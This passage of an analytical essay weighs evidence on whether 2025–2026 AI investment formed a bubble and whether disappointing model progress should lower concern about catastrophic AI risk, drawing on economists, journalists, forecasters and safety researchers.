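The spending column shows each company's total capital spending, so Amazon's figure also covers its warehouses. The revenue column leaves out any extra advertising that Google and Meta sold because AI improved their targeting. Both choices make the gap look wider. But Zitron noted that $10 billion of Microsoft's $13 billion came from OpenAI, which paid little more than it cost Microsoft to run the servers. The companies also ended up spending more than he had expected. By the autumn, *Big Tech Needs $2 Trillion In AI Revenue By 2030* put the two-year total for just four of them above $628 billion.

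Other writers got very different ratios by choosing different revenues.

| Who | Spending | Revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zitron, July 2025 | $560bn, five companies over two years | $35bn, the same companies | 16 to 1 |
| Derek Thompson, 2 October 2025 | More than $500bn, projected for the US | $12bn, from American consumers | Over 40 to 1 |
| Azeem Azhar, quoted by Thompson on 15 October 2025 | $400bn on data centres in 2025 | $60bn, all AI revenue | Nearly 7 to 1 |

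Azhar, an investor and author, made the fairest comparison, because businesses buy a lot of AI too. He also gave historical ratios of about 4 to 1 for telecoms companies in the dot-com boom and 2 to 1 for American railways in the 1870s.

A data centre is supposed to earn money for years, so even a ratio of 7 to 1 does not mean that companies lose six dollars in every seven. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Thompson that chips make up about 60% of the cost. If companies spend $400 billion, the chips last five years and everything else lasts fifteen, the yearly cost of wear is about $59 billion, almost exactly Azhar's figure for revenue. If the chips last only three years, it is $91 billion. Electricity, staff and interest add to this, as does each further year of building. The big companies typically assume in their accounts that chips last five years, while Thompson reported that most analysts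 expected the companies to replace their most advanced chips after two or three.

### AI's share of American growth

Many of the autumn articles warned that AI was propping up the whole American economy. The figure they cited most came from the Harvard economist Jason Furman. He calculated that investment in data centres and information-processing technology accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025, and that without it the economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1% (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*).

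The 92% is easy to misread because Furman's figure counted investment without subtracting imports. Economists subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so if an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports each rise by $1 million and GDP does not change. Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year* reports that Goldman Sachs later concluded AI had added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025. It also cites an estimate of 39% for the third quarter from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

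The 2026 figures fall in between. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Board attributed 0.73 percentage points of the first quarter's 2.1% growth to AI, or about a third, after subtracting 0.45 points for imported computers and parts. For the second quarter, James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, estimated that technology investment made up 44% to 50% of growth over the year, before subtracting imports.

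None of these numbers is evidence of a bubble, because useful investment raises GDP just as wasteful investment does. They help in estimating how much a crash would hurt, though Furman's version overstates that. If companies stopped buying Taiwanese servers, much of the immediate loss would fall on Taiwan. The indirect loss could be larger, since Americans who own technology shares would feel poorer and spend less.

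Kedrosky's worry did not depend on a crash. He argued that the telecoms boom of the 1990s had drawn in so much capital that small manufacturers struggled to raise money, and that data centres were now having the same effect. A private equity firm with $500 billion would rather make a few enormous investments than keep track of hundreds of small factories.

### Suppliers who pay their customers

In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion to help OpenAI build data centres full of Nvidia's chips, as IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) noted. Similar ties were common in the industry. Microsoft owned part of OpenAI and rented servers to it, and Amazon did the same with Anthropic.

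Such a deal can make demand look stronger than it is. If Nvidia puts $10 billion into OpenAI and OpenAI spends it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia reports $10 billion in sales although no outside customer has paid for anything. Investors see the sales and bid up Nvidia's shares. Nvidia ends up with a valuable stake as well as the sale if people later pay OpenAI enough, but otherwise it loses the value of its stake and a large customer. Azhar recalled that the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel had lent billions to new telephone and internet companies, which used the loans to buy the lenders' equipment and then defaulted.

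The columnists were right to worry about these deals, but the deals accounted for only part of the demand. By Zitron's own figures, 42% of Nvidia's revenue came from Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tesla. Unlike Lucent's borrowers, most of these companies had large profits from other businesses. But Microsoft bought many of its chips to serve OpenAI, so some of this demand also depended on whether OpenAI could keep paying.

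OpenAI's spending promises were the least secure part of the AI investment boom. Oracle's shares jumped by a quarter when OpenAI agreed to pay it $60 billion a year for computing. Michael Cembalest of JP Morgan observed that OpenAI did not yet earn that much and Oracle had not yet built the facilities. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey wrote in *The AI Bubble's Shaky Math* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) that OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of computing by November 2025. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion.

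### The August sell-off and the figure of 95%

Altman himself spoke of a bubble at a dinner with reporters in mid-August. "When bubbles happen, smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth," he said. A few days later, *Fortune* reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, according to an MIT study. Technology shares fell, and the S&P 500 lost $1 trillion.

Marcus told Lichtenberg that GPT-5 was the main cause. The timing makes that doubtful, since the model was almost two weeks old by then. The index also recovered that Friday, when the Federal Reserve chairman hinted at lower interest rates. Kahn (2025) argued in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* that investors had misread both pieces of news. Altman had not been talking about publicly traded companies, and the failures in the study had less to do with the technology than the headlines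 implied.

The study was *The GenAI Divide*, from an MIT project called NANDA. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours took it apart in 2026 and traced the number to three results:

- 60% of the organisations had looked into custom AI tools, meaning tools built or bought for one particular task.
- 20% had run a pilot.
- 5% had put such a tool into use successfully.

The study's headline figure included as failures the 80% of organisations that had never tried a custom tool. A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. To count as a success, a tool also had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, which is a demanding standard for any new business software.

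The study's sample was very small. *Fortune*'s original story, *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), gave the sample as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but according to Wiblin the study itself reports 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. If the 5% comes from the interviews, it represents two or three organisations. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16% for three successes out of 52, and from 7% to 65% for three out of roughly ten pilots. Both ranges assume that the researchers picked organisations at random, and nothing suggests they did.

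Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) had complained within days that the 95% figure appeared in a single sentence with no explanation of where it came from. Few other journalists could check, because the study was available only on request through an online form. The study recommended AI agent software as a remedy, and its authors were developing software of that kind.

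Wiblin is a little too generous to AI when he calls a 25% success rate "very impressive", because ten pilots are too few to support either a good or a bad conclusion. The 80% of companies that had not tried a custom tool also mattered to investors, because those companies were not paying for one. But the same study found that staff at more than 90% of the companies regularly used general chatbots for work, and the makers of those chatbots do get paid.

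A survey by the consultancy McKinsey was a better source for the same worry. In it, 71% of companies used generative AI, and more than 80% said it had made no tangible difference to their earnings. The press nevertheless kept citing the MIT figure for much longer. *When it all comes crashing down* (2025), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was still repeating it in December.

### The autumn articles

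*The Atlantic* published the most careful version of the bubble argument on 7 September, in an article by Rogé Karma that Inside View (2025) reproduced. Karma started from METR's trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. He doubted that AI was about to transform the rest of the economy if it did not help in programming, its best field. He compared the profits that investors expected with those they had seen, and warned that a crash might be worse than the one after the dot-com boom, when the S&P 500 fell by nearly half. AI investment was already a larger share of the economy than telecoms investment had been at its peak.

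Karma acknowledged that he could be wrong, and quoted Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who thinks new technologies follow a "J-curve", in which productivity falls while businesses learn to use them and rises afterwards. Brynjolfsson expected AI's benefits to take off in the second half of the 2020s. Karma also described an odd possibility in which AI does not raise productivity but companies cut jobs anyway because their managers believe it does, the same mistake METR's programmers made about their own work.

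At the end of October The Atlantic followed with *Here's How the AI Crash Happens* (2025), by Matteo Wong and Charlie Warzel, which described how losses could spread. Hedge funds that had borrowed to buy technology shares would have to sell quickly, which would push prices down for pension funds, insurers and ordinary savers. If private equity firms that had invested in data centres also got into trouble, a second crash could follow. The sequence is plausible, but it describes what would happen after a crash and gives little reason to expect one. A later Atlantic article, *Who Cares If AI Brings Down the Economy?*, covered technology leaders who accepted that AI was a bubble and welcomed it, arguing that bubbles leave great companies behind.

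Derek Thompson, a former *Atlantic* writer with his own newsletter, argued both sides within a fortnight. In *This Is How the AI Bubble Will Pop* (Thompson, 2025), published on 2 October, he wrote that AI companies were spending about $300 billion every ten months, as much in today's money as the Apollo programme cost over more than a decade. He also described Thinking Machines, a start-up that raised $2 billion at a valuation of $10 billion without releasing a product or telling investors what it was going to make. And he reported that big companies were keeping data-centre costs off their own books by moving them into separate legal entities.

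The article's popularity made Thompson uneasy. On 15 October, in *Why AI Is Not a Bubble\**, Thompson (2025) noted that Jeff Bezos, the head of Goldman Sachs and even OpenAI's chairman were now warning of a bubble or a fall, while hardly anyone was selling. He wondered whether such wide agreement was a sign that everyone was wrong. Two days later, Azhar argued on Thompson's podcast that the talk of an AI bubble was itself a bubble.

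Agreement among commentators is poor evidence for or against a bubble, and investors were divided. In a Bank of America survey of fund managers that same month, 54% thought AI shares were in a bubble and 38% did not, according to *Is the AI industry in a bubble?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Official bodies were particularly worried about share prices. In early October 2025 the Bank of England's financial policy committee warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had grown, and that valuations of AI-focused technology companies looked especially stretched. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, compared share valuations with those of the internet boom 25 years earlier. The IMF's chief economist thought a bust was possible but less likely to cause a financial crisis, because technology companies were using their own cash to pay for most of the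 construction. That was reassuring at the time, but became less so as Oracle and others borrowed more.

### The fifty-billion-dollar market

Newport asked Marcus and Zitron to predict generative AI's effect on the economy in the coming years. Zitron called it "a fifty-billion-dollar market, not a trillion-dollar market". Marcus agreed on $50 billion, or "maybe a hundred". Neither gave a date or said what the figure measured, but the natural reading is yearly revenue from customers. Marcus estimated that month that the sector was taking in about $25 billion a year, so he was allowing for revenue to double and perhaps double again.

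Revenue passed the lower figure in about eight months. In April 2026, Kelsey Piper compared Zitron's forecasts with what had happened since, in an article for The Argument titled *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*. OpenAI was reporting revenue of $2 billion a month, and Anthropic's monthly revenue had risen from $700 million in December to between $2.3 billion and $2.5 billion. Together, the two companies were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of at least $52 billion, not counting Google, Microsoft or other companies.

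Marcus's prediction of "maybe a hundred" has probably failed as well. Even if OpenAI did not grow at all after April and Anthropic kept adding the same dollar amount each month as it had over the winter, the two would be taking in about $94 billion a year by December 2026. The rest of the industry would easily supply the other $6 billion. But the claim "not a trillion-dollar market" remains untested, since revenue would have to grow about another tenfold to refute it.

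Zitron disputed the figures. He suspected OpenAI of counting free usage as sales, though he admitted he had no proof, and he thought Anthropic's growth was too fast to be real. Piper replied that this would be a straightforward crime. She also pointed out that his argument had changed a lot since 2024, when he said that businesses weren't buying AI and that the models had nearly stopped improving. The accusation has become harder to sustain since Anthropic went public, because companies that sell shares to the American public have to publish audited accounts.

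In that sale, on 19 November 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion. The Associated Press called it the biggest public offering ever. By the end of the day the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Fourteen months earlier, Karma had given its value as $183 billion, as an example of a price far above revenue. The shares fell below $83 within a week, then stood about 45% above it by 4 December, according to *Fortune*. Such quick swings show that investors had no firm idea of what the company was worth.

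Two days before Anthropic's offering, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and profit of $65.3 billion (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). Zitron's July 2025 essay had emphasized that Nvidia's annual growth slowed from 101% to 69% over four quarters. Growth was now 103%, faster than in any of those quarters. But Nvidia's sales are other companies' spending, and Lucent's sales also looked excellent until its customers defaulted. Nvidia's results show that the building continued, but not whether the builders will get their money back.

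### Why the missing crash settles little

In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked whether share prices showed "irrational exuberance". The market kept rising for more than three years before it collapsed. His worry looked foolish in 1998 and wise by 2002, although both judgments were about the same 1996 prices. A bubble can last as long as people keep putting money in, so a rising market does not rule one out. A crash would not prove there had been one either, because a war over Taiwan or a jump in interest rates could bring down sensibly priced shares.

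In *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?* (Hendrix, 2025), the economist Ryan Cummings thought an AI bubble was likely but said nobody could establish it in advance. That seems right about share prices, which depend on profits many years away. The other two meanings of "bubble" are easier to test.

| Meaning of "bubble" | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares cost too much | Years of profits well below what prices assumed | Profits catch up with prices |
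| Companies built too much | Idle chips, falling rents for computing, defaults | Full data centres at prices that cover new chips |
| AI is worth little | Customers leave once prices cover all costs | Customers renew and pay more |

By this standard, the evidence is against the claim that AI is worth little. Piper reports that by spring 2026 about 30% of the 500 largest American companies had contracts with a leading AI start-up, and more than half of Americans used a chatbot every week. Some of those customers paid less than it cost to serve them, which is a reason for caution. Still, if someone pays $100 a month for a product and neither fraud nor fashion explains it, that is decent evidence that they find the product useful. Piper listed her own uses, from reproducing academic papers to finding her son's soccer club.

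Whether the industry has overbuilt is still undecided. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach put the large companies' capital spending for 2026 at between $660 billion and $690 billion, and estimated that direct AI revenue covered roughly 15% of the portion spent on AI. Azhar's ratio for 2025 was almost the same. Revenue had grown very fast, but so had spending, so the industry was no closer to covering its costs.

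### The case for a crash after 2026

Some arguments for a crash have held up poorly. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, argued that the bubble must pop because scaling must fail, but the models kept improving. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) called the investment a trillion-dollar bet on imminent superintelligence, but customers who pay for programming help are not betting on superintelligence. Cory Doctorow told Salon (2026) in June that a $700 billion bubble had become a $1.4 trillion bubble in a year. Doubled spending is not in itself a sign of trouble when revenue doubles too.

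The better arguments assume that AI works and is useful. One is that the industry now needs a very large amount of revenue. Dubach cites an estimate of $600 billion a year by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia. Cahn calculated it in 2024 by doubling Nvidia's yearly data-centre sales to cover the other costs of a data centre, then doubling again to leave a margin for the companies that sell AI to customers. The same calculation now gives $1.7 trillion, which each year's chips would have to bring in over their working lives. Piper puts the combined salaries of American software engineers and testers at about $250 billion a year, and she doubts that programming alone could justify the planned construction.

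Zitron's estimate that big technology companies need $2 trillion of AI revenue by 2030 is not outlandish, because the consultancy Bain reached the same total for the industry. Bain expected revenue to fall $800 billion short. Critics often quote that shortfall, but the forecast also implies AI revenue of $1.2 trillion, twelve times Marcus's upper limit. Investors could therefore lose a lot of money even in a market far bigger than the sceptics thought possible.

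In a 2026 essay reposted as *Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta to spend $1 trillion in 2027 on AI*, Zitron also calculated that OpenAI supplied more than 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, then $37 billion a year. That would be about $26 billion, slightly more than OpenAI's entire revenue at the rate it reported in March. If the figures are even roughly right, OpenAI was paying Microsoft with its investors' money. It had just raised $122 billion, and Zitron expected it to lose at least $25 billion in 2026, so the money would last nearly five years if the losses stayed the same. But they may not, because OpenAI's revenue growth was reportedly stagnating, according to an early December headline in *Fortune*.

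Competition may be the most serious problem. Epoch AI studied GPT-5's finances and found that OpenAI made money by running the model, but not enough to recover the cost of developing it before a newer model replaced it. Piper thinks the race between OpenAI and Anthropic could easily bankrupt the loser, or both companies if Google pulls ahead or someone releases an equally good model for free. The economist Brad DeLong made a similar forecast in *The AI-Bubble's Most Likely Endgame Looks to Be Not Apocalypse* (2025). He expected companies that sell access to their own LLMs to be "lousy businesses" that leave behind plenty of useful things, which he called compost.

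It is uncertain how much of use an AI crash would leave behind. Frey noted that the fibre-optic cable of the 1990s still works. An AI crash would leave buildings, power lines and trained models, but most of the money has gone into chips. If the pessimists are right about how fast chips age, anyone who bought them at a bankruptcy sale in 2028 would have only a year or two to find a use for them.

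## Whether slower progress would mean less danger

In his column about the end of the AI bubble, Hiltzik also declared that fear of AI as a threat had halted. He didn't explain how a weak product launch could settle that, and neither did Calcalist when it called the scientists' fears misplaced. White House officials were just as brief. Lovely (2025), in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, quoted David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, as declaring that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Written out, the reasoning seems to be:

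1. An AI catastrophe requires AGI.
2. AGI requires fast progress in LLMs.
3. Progress in LLMs has slowed.
4. So the danger can be set aside.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because progress that has slowed may speed up again. The argument also needs a reason to think progress will stay slow.

### Catastrophe without AGI

To start an epidemic, a person needs a motive and enough technical help. In the same week that reviewers called GPT-5 a letdown, OpenAI treated its reasoning model as possibly able to give a novice that help. A year later, in its *GPT-5.6 August update*, OpenAI treated its new models as High capability in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but not in AI self-improvement. By these ratings, a model can be dangerous in one field without being highly capable of self-improvement, which most stories about runaway AI depend on. The ratings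 are partly precautionary, however, and severe biological harm is far less than human extinction.

The evidence is easier to see for cyberattacks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) accepts that the worst risks may never arrive if AI progress stalls, but argues that existing models already strain computer defences once they have tools and can act in several steps. Roger McNamee, a former investor in Google and Facebook, thinks rogue technology won't kill anyone. Yet in *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* (2026), he listed the hacking of Hugging Face and of Australian government agencies among the industry's offences. These attacks did not require AGI, though they were also nowhere near a catastrophe.

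The premise that slower progress means less danger is fairly good for extinction and permanent loss of control, which probably require something like AGI. It is much weaker for mass death. Misuse can also become easier even if the best models stop improving, because a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper.

### AGI without fast progress in LLMs

In August 2024, a year before GPT-5, Kelsey Piper considered in a Vox newsletter what a failed model would mean for safety. She thought it plausible that the next very expensive models would disappoint. She quoted the engineer Alex Irpan, who saw a low chance that bigger language models would get all the way to dangerous AI, but one "still higher than I'm comfortable with".

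Piper also doubted that sceptics and worriers disagreed as much as it seemed. Marcus had told her that superintelligence was possible but would need some new approach combined with LLMs. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who worries about catastrophe, thought a powerful system might use a language model as a car uses an engine, with many other parts around it. It is hard to think of an experiment that would distinguish these two positions.

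The speed of progress affects when AGI arrives, but whether it ever arrives depends on whether current methods can produce it and whether anyone finds better ones. A disappointing year for LLMs might even make better methods more likely, if it sends researchers and money towards other ideas.

### How long the slowdown lasted

The evidence of August 2025 allowed for a mild slowdown since 2023, and the measurements of 2026 showed progress speeding up. The AI Futures Project's own dates followed the same course. After the group had pushed its forecasts back during 2025, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. (An automated coder, in the group's terms, is AI that a company would sooner keep than all its human software engineers.)

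METR then estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% under even their most aggressive model. That should lower confidence in their models as well as in slow progress. Still, someone who stopped worrying in August 2025 because the predicted dates had moved back would have had to start worrying again within eight months.

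### Later, or less likely

Most columnists did not say which conclusion they wanted readers to draw. There are at least four, and each needs different evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The danger is later | A slowdown in ability that lasts |
| The danger is less likely | Signs that AGI may never come, or that people will use extra time to make it safer |
| Those who warned are discredited | Their dated forecasts, scored against events |
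| The warnings were sales talk | Signs that people warn mainly when they profit from it |

A disappointing model is evidence that the danger will come later, and Piper thought people should take it that way. If a company promised a powerful, dangerous system and failed to deliver it, she wanted people to be glad of the extra time to work out a policy. But she expected to hear that "it turns out we didn't need AI safety", because many people equated the case for safety with the claim that superintelligence was a few years away.

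In December 2025, *MIT Technology Review* published Garrison Lovely's interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. Most said that their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year, but none of those he quoted had stopped worrying about catastrophe. That is roughly what one would expect from people who work on the problem, so their reasons matter more than their agreement.

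Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, changed his forecast the most. His median estimate for fully automated AI research went from about three years away to five or six, partly because a shortage of good training data had proved a bigger obstacle than he expected. "Thank God we have more time," he said. He also warned that his numbers were more or less made up, and found it scary that people thought progress had stopped.

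Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor and author of *Human Compatible*, thought there was a 75% chance that the breakthroughs the industry needed would come too late to stop the bubble from bursting. So he agreed with much of what the columnists were saying, but he still wasn't reassured. He told Lovely that the case for safety "isn't about imminence". If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2067, he said, nobody would propose waiting until 2066 to think about it.

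The asteroid analogy is useful, but it assumes a known object on a known course. People preparing for superintelligence don't know whether or when it will come, or what kind of machine it will be. A safety researcher in 1985, for example, could have spent a career on the wrong kind of AI.

David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, expected international coordination on AI to take decades, so he argued that the work would be urgent even if dangerous AI were also decades away. His "decades" is a rough estimate, but arms-control agreements have often taken a long time. Treaties and inspection depend less on the details of the technology than engineering does.

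Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, said that even a 1% or 0.1% chance of an accident that killed billions of people was unacceptable. If he is right, no plausible amount of disappointment with GPT-5 would justify dismissing the danger. But his argument depends on the chance being at least that high, and he needs some independent reason to think it is. Anyone can attach a 0.1% chance to a frightening story, and Newport complained that the worry about superintelligence had begun in just this way.

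Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that award, pointed instead to people who were "hard to dismiss" and now called the technology dangerous, such as Eric Schmidt. He and Schmidt had recently gone to China together to explain the dangers to the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, a member of the Politburo. That is another reason not to read Schmidt's August essay as dismissing the danger.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought people were overlooking how much timelines had already shrunk. Researchers used to expect AGI to take many decades, and most now expected it in a few years to 20 years. A delay of two or three years is small compared with that change.

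Extra years make a catastrophe less likely only if people use them to prepare. Ladish hoped that researchers would learn to understand the models before they became hard to control. Kokotajlo told Lovely that AI policy "seems to be getting worse". If officials hear that AGI is further away and stop preparing for it, the delay may bring little benefit.

### An illustrative calculation

A worked example shows how far a poor launch should move somebody. All the numbers are invented.

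Suppose a reader thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that a launch as poor as GPT-5's has an 80% chance of happening if progress is slow and a 40% chance if it is fast, since companies can botch launches even when progress is fast. In 100 possible worlds, 50 with fast progress and 50 with slow, the launch would go badly in 20 of the fast worlds and 40 of the slow ones. Fast progress accounts for 20 of those 60 poor launches, so after seeing one, the reader's estimate of the chance of fast progress falls from 50% to about 33%.

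Now suppose that catastrophe has a 10% chance under fast progress and a 2% chance under slow progress. Before the launch, the total risk is

0.50 × 10% + 0.50 × 2% = 6%

and after the launch it is

0.33 × 10% + 0.67 × 2% = 4.7%

The reader has become much more doubtful about fast progress, but the risk has fallen by only about a fifth. Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumptions | Risk before | Risk after | Fall |
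|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.0% | 4.7% | 22% |
| A poor launch is ten times as likely under slow progress (80% against 8%) | 6.0% | 2.7% | 55% |
| Slow progress carries no risk | 5.0% | 3.3% | 33% |
| A poor launch is ten times as likely under slow progress, which carries no risk | 5.0% | 0.9% | 82% |
| Slow progress only postpones the same 10% risk | 10% | 10% | None |

A columnist could come close to dismissing the danger only by believing both that the launch was overwhelming evidence of slow progress and that slow progress is almost perfectly safe. Both beliefs are hard to defend. Much of what went wrong on launch day came from a broken router, which can happen at any speed of progress, and biological misuse is a risk even if models improve slowly. Ryan Greenblatt's revisions after GPT-5 followed a similar pattern, as he cut his estimate for 2029 sharply but his estimate for 2033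 only slightly.

The same arithmetic applies to evidence of faster progress. If the results of 2026 were four times as likely under fast progress as under slow, belief in fast progress would rise from 33% to 67%, and the risk would rise to 7.3%, above where it started. Anyone who thought GPT-5 was a reason for less concern should therefore have become more concerned in 2026.

### Whether the forecasters were discredited

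Toner worried that aggressive forecasts were setting up "a boy-who-cried-wolf moment". If AGI did not arrive in 2027, people would say that the forecasters had made fools of themselves and nobody should listen to them again. She thought this unfair to someone who had called 2027 only 20% likely. She also expected it to discredit people who shared the forecasters' concern but had never given a short timeline.

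Readers often took "AI 2027" to be more certain than it was. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) described it as asserting that superintelligent AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had two endings, one of them more hopeful, and presented its scenario as one of many possible futures. A title with a year in it was always going to be read as a prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their medians were somewhat later. That difference matters when the likely dates have a long tail, and the note would have been more useful to readers in April, when the scenario was published.

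The scenario did make checkable claims. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the forecast pace, an estimate that Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 75% that July. If the pace had stayed at 65%, the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would have taken place between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. They were grading their own forecast, though against published numbers. The forecast was wrong, since progress in the first year was about a third slower than predicted, but it was closer than a forecast that progress had stalled.

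A wider comparison of forecasts also favours the people who expected rapid progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Those who were too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked pretty well. Todd includes his own forecasts among those that were too slow.

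The pace of AI progress doesn't show whether the warnings of catastrophe are correct. A forecaster can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it kills people, so a good record on speed is a reason to take their timeline seriously but only a weak reason to believe their warnings.

### Whether the warnings were sales talk

McNamee thinks the industry talked about existential risk to make AI seem inevitable and to avoid responsibility for the harm it was already doing. Others suspect that a company advertises its product by calling it dangerous, because software capable of killing everyone would presumably also be capable of routine office work.

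In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who helped write "AI 2027", collected evidence against the idea that AI companies are behind the concern about AI safety. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, only Yann LeCun now runs an AI company, and he is also the only one who isn't worried.

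Alexander also showed that at least one company head worried about AI before he had a financial interest in it. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, took part in a long recorded debate about the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

This is strong evidence that the warnings did not begin as marketing, but weaker evidence about how companies use them now, because a sincere belief can also be good advertising. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, explains why sincere warnings and advertising sound alike. He reduces the case for concern to two claims, that AI will become transformative and that this carries a real chance of human extinction. Investors act mainly on the first claim, which optimists also make. He recalls that people worried about AI advised him to buy Nvidia shares.

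GPT-5's quality has almost no bearing on whether the warnings were sales talk. If they were, that would have been just as true had the model been brilliant.

### Scherer on the bubble as the real threat

Some critics thought people feared the wrong danger. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, also expected an AI crisis, but one caused by people overestimating the technology. He complained that even politicians hostile to Silicon Valley had accepted its claims about AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, had published a warning that AI could replace 97 million American jobs, a figure his staff got by asking ChatGPT. Sanders had also told the Senate that superintelligence might threaten the human race.

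Scherer makes a good argument that slower progress could cause an economic crash. He expected big technology companies to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, with more and more of it borrowed. Many of the loans fall due within a few years, so AI could transform the economy by 2040 and still cause a crash in 2028 if it arrives too late for the loans to be repaid on time. Eight technology companies made up nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500, and the government had loosened rules that kept private lending funds away from workers' retirement accounts. According to The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt Law School also thinks a crash could resemble the one in 2008. Yglesias is less worried, and points out that the workers and materials now going into AI would otherwise be used for something else.

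The article's technical half is much weaker. Scherer argues that LLMs understand nothing and that linking them into agents often just repeats and amplifies their errors. He relies on METR's first trial with programmers, which tested tools from early 2025. His account is hard to reconcile with agents that finish a week's work, or with the proofs of 2026.

Scherer also writes as though policymakers had to choose between dealing with the bubble and preventing a catastrophe. But financial regulators can limit risky lending while other officials test models for biological dangers. Where attention really is scarce, which risk should come first depends on numbers he doesn't give. A repeat of 2008 would hurt far more people than a harmless chatbot, but unlike a recession, extinction is permanent. To put the bubble first, he has to show that the chance of catastrophe is tiny, and evidence that shares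 are overpriced doesn't show that.

Finally, he argues that once officials accept that an AI revolution is imminent, they debate policy on the industry's terms. This is a fair tactical warning to people like Sanders, but a belief's usefulness to the industry has no bearing on whether it is true.

### Marcus on the own goal

In a 2026 essay, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argued that people who wanted to slow AI down had sped it up by announcing that AGI was near. He said they had given the LLM companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the technology was vital to the nation's survival.

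Marcus's main example was a dispute over military use. Amodei had resisted letting the government use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones without a human in charge. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, then turned to Altman, who signed a contract that Marcus considered weak and full of loopholes. Marcus thought the hype was "perhaps in part" why Hegseth had been so aggressive, and he feared that unreliable AI would cause accidental escalation in war. He drew on an essay by Casey Mock, who complained that people worried about AI had treated politicians as sensible people who respond to careful arguments.

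The mechanism is plausible, but "perhaps in part" is about as much as Marcus's evidence supports. ChatGPT's popularity and rivalry with China would have attracted investment and military interest anyway. Alexander's history supports Marcus's argument better than Marcus's own example does. In 2017 Amodei feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and he later led one of the companies at the front of that race. This record clears him of cynicism, but it also suggests that worry about AI helped create a competitor.

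If Marcus is right, the danger is greater, because the race has accelerated and governments have been reckless. His essay therefore can't support the conclusion that people may relax, and he doesn't draw it. He wants society to work much harder on AI safety and says of a timeline of 10 to 20 years that "it's not a lot", a view close to Krueger's.

He also published part of a draft from the summer of 2025, in which he wrote that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test". One of his objections, which held for about a year, was that he could hardly find any domain in which LLMs acted autonomously. If short timelines turn out to be roughly right, the people he accuses of crying wolf will have provided a useful warning as well as free publicity, and he has to weigh one against the other.

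### What a crash would do to the risk

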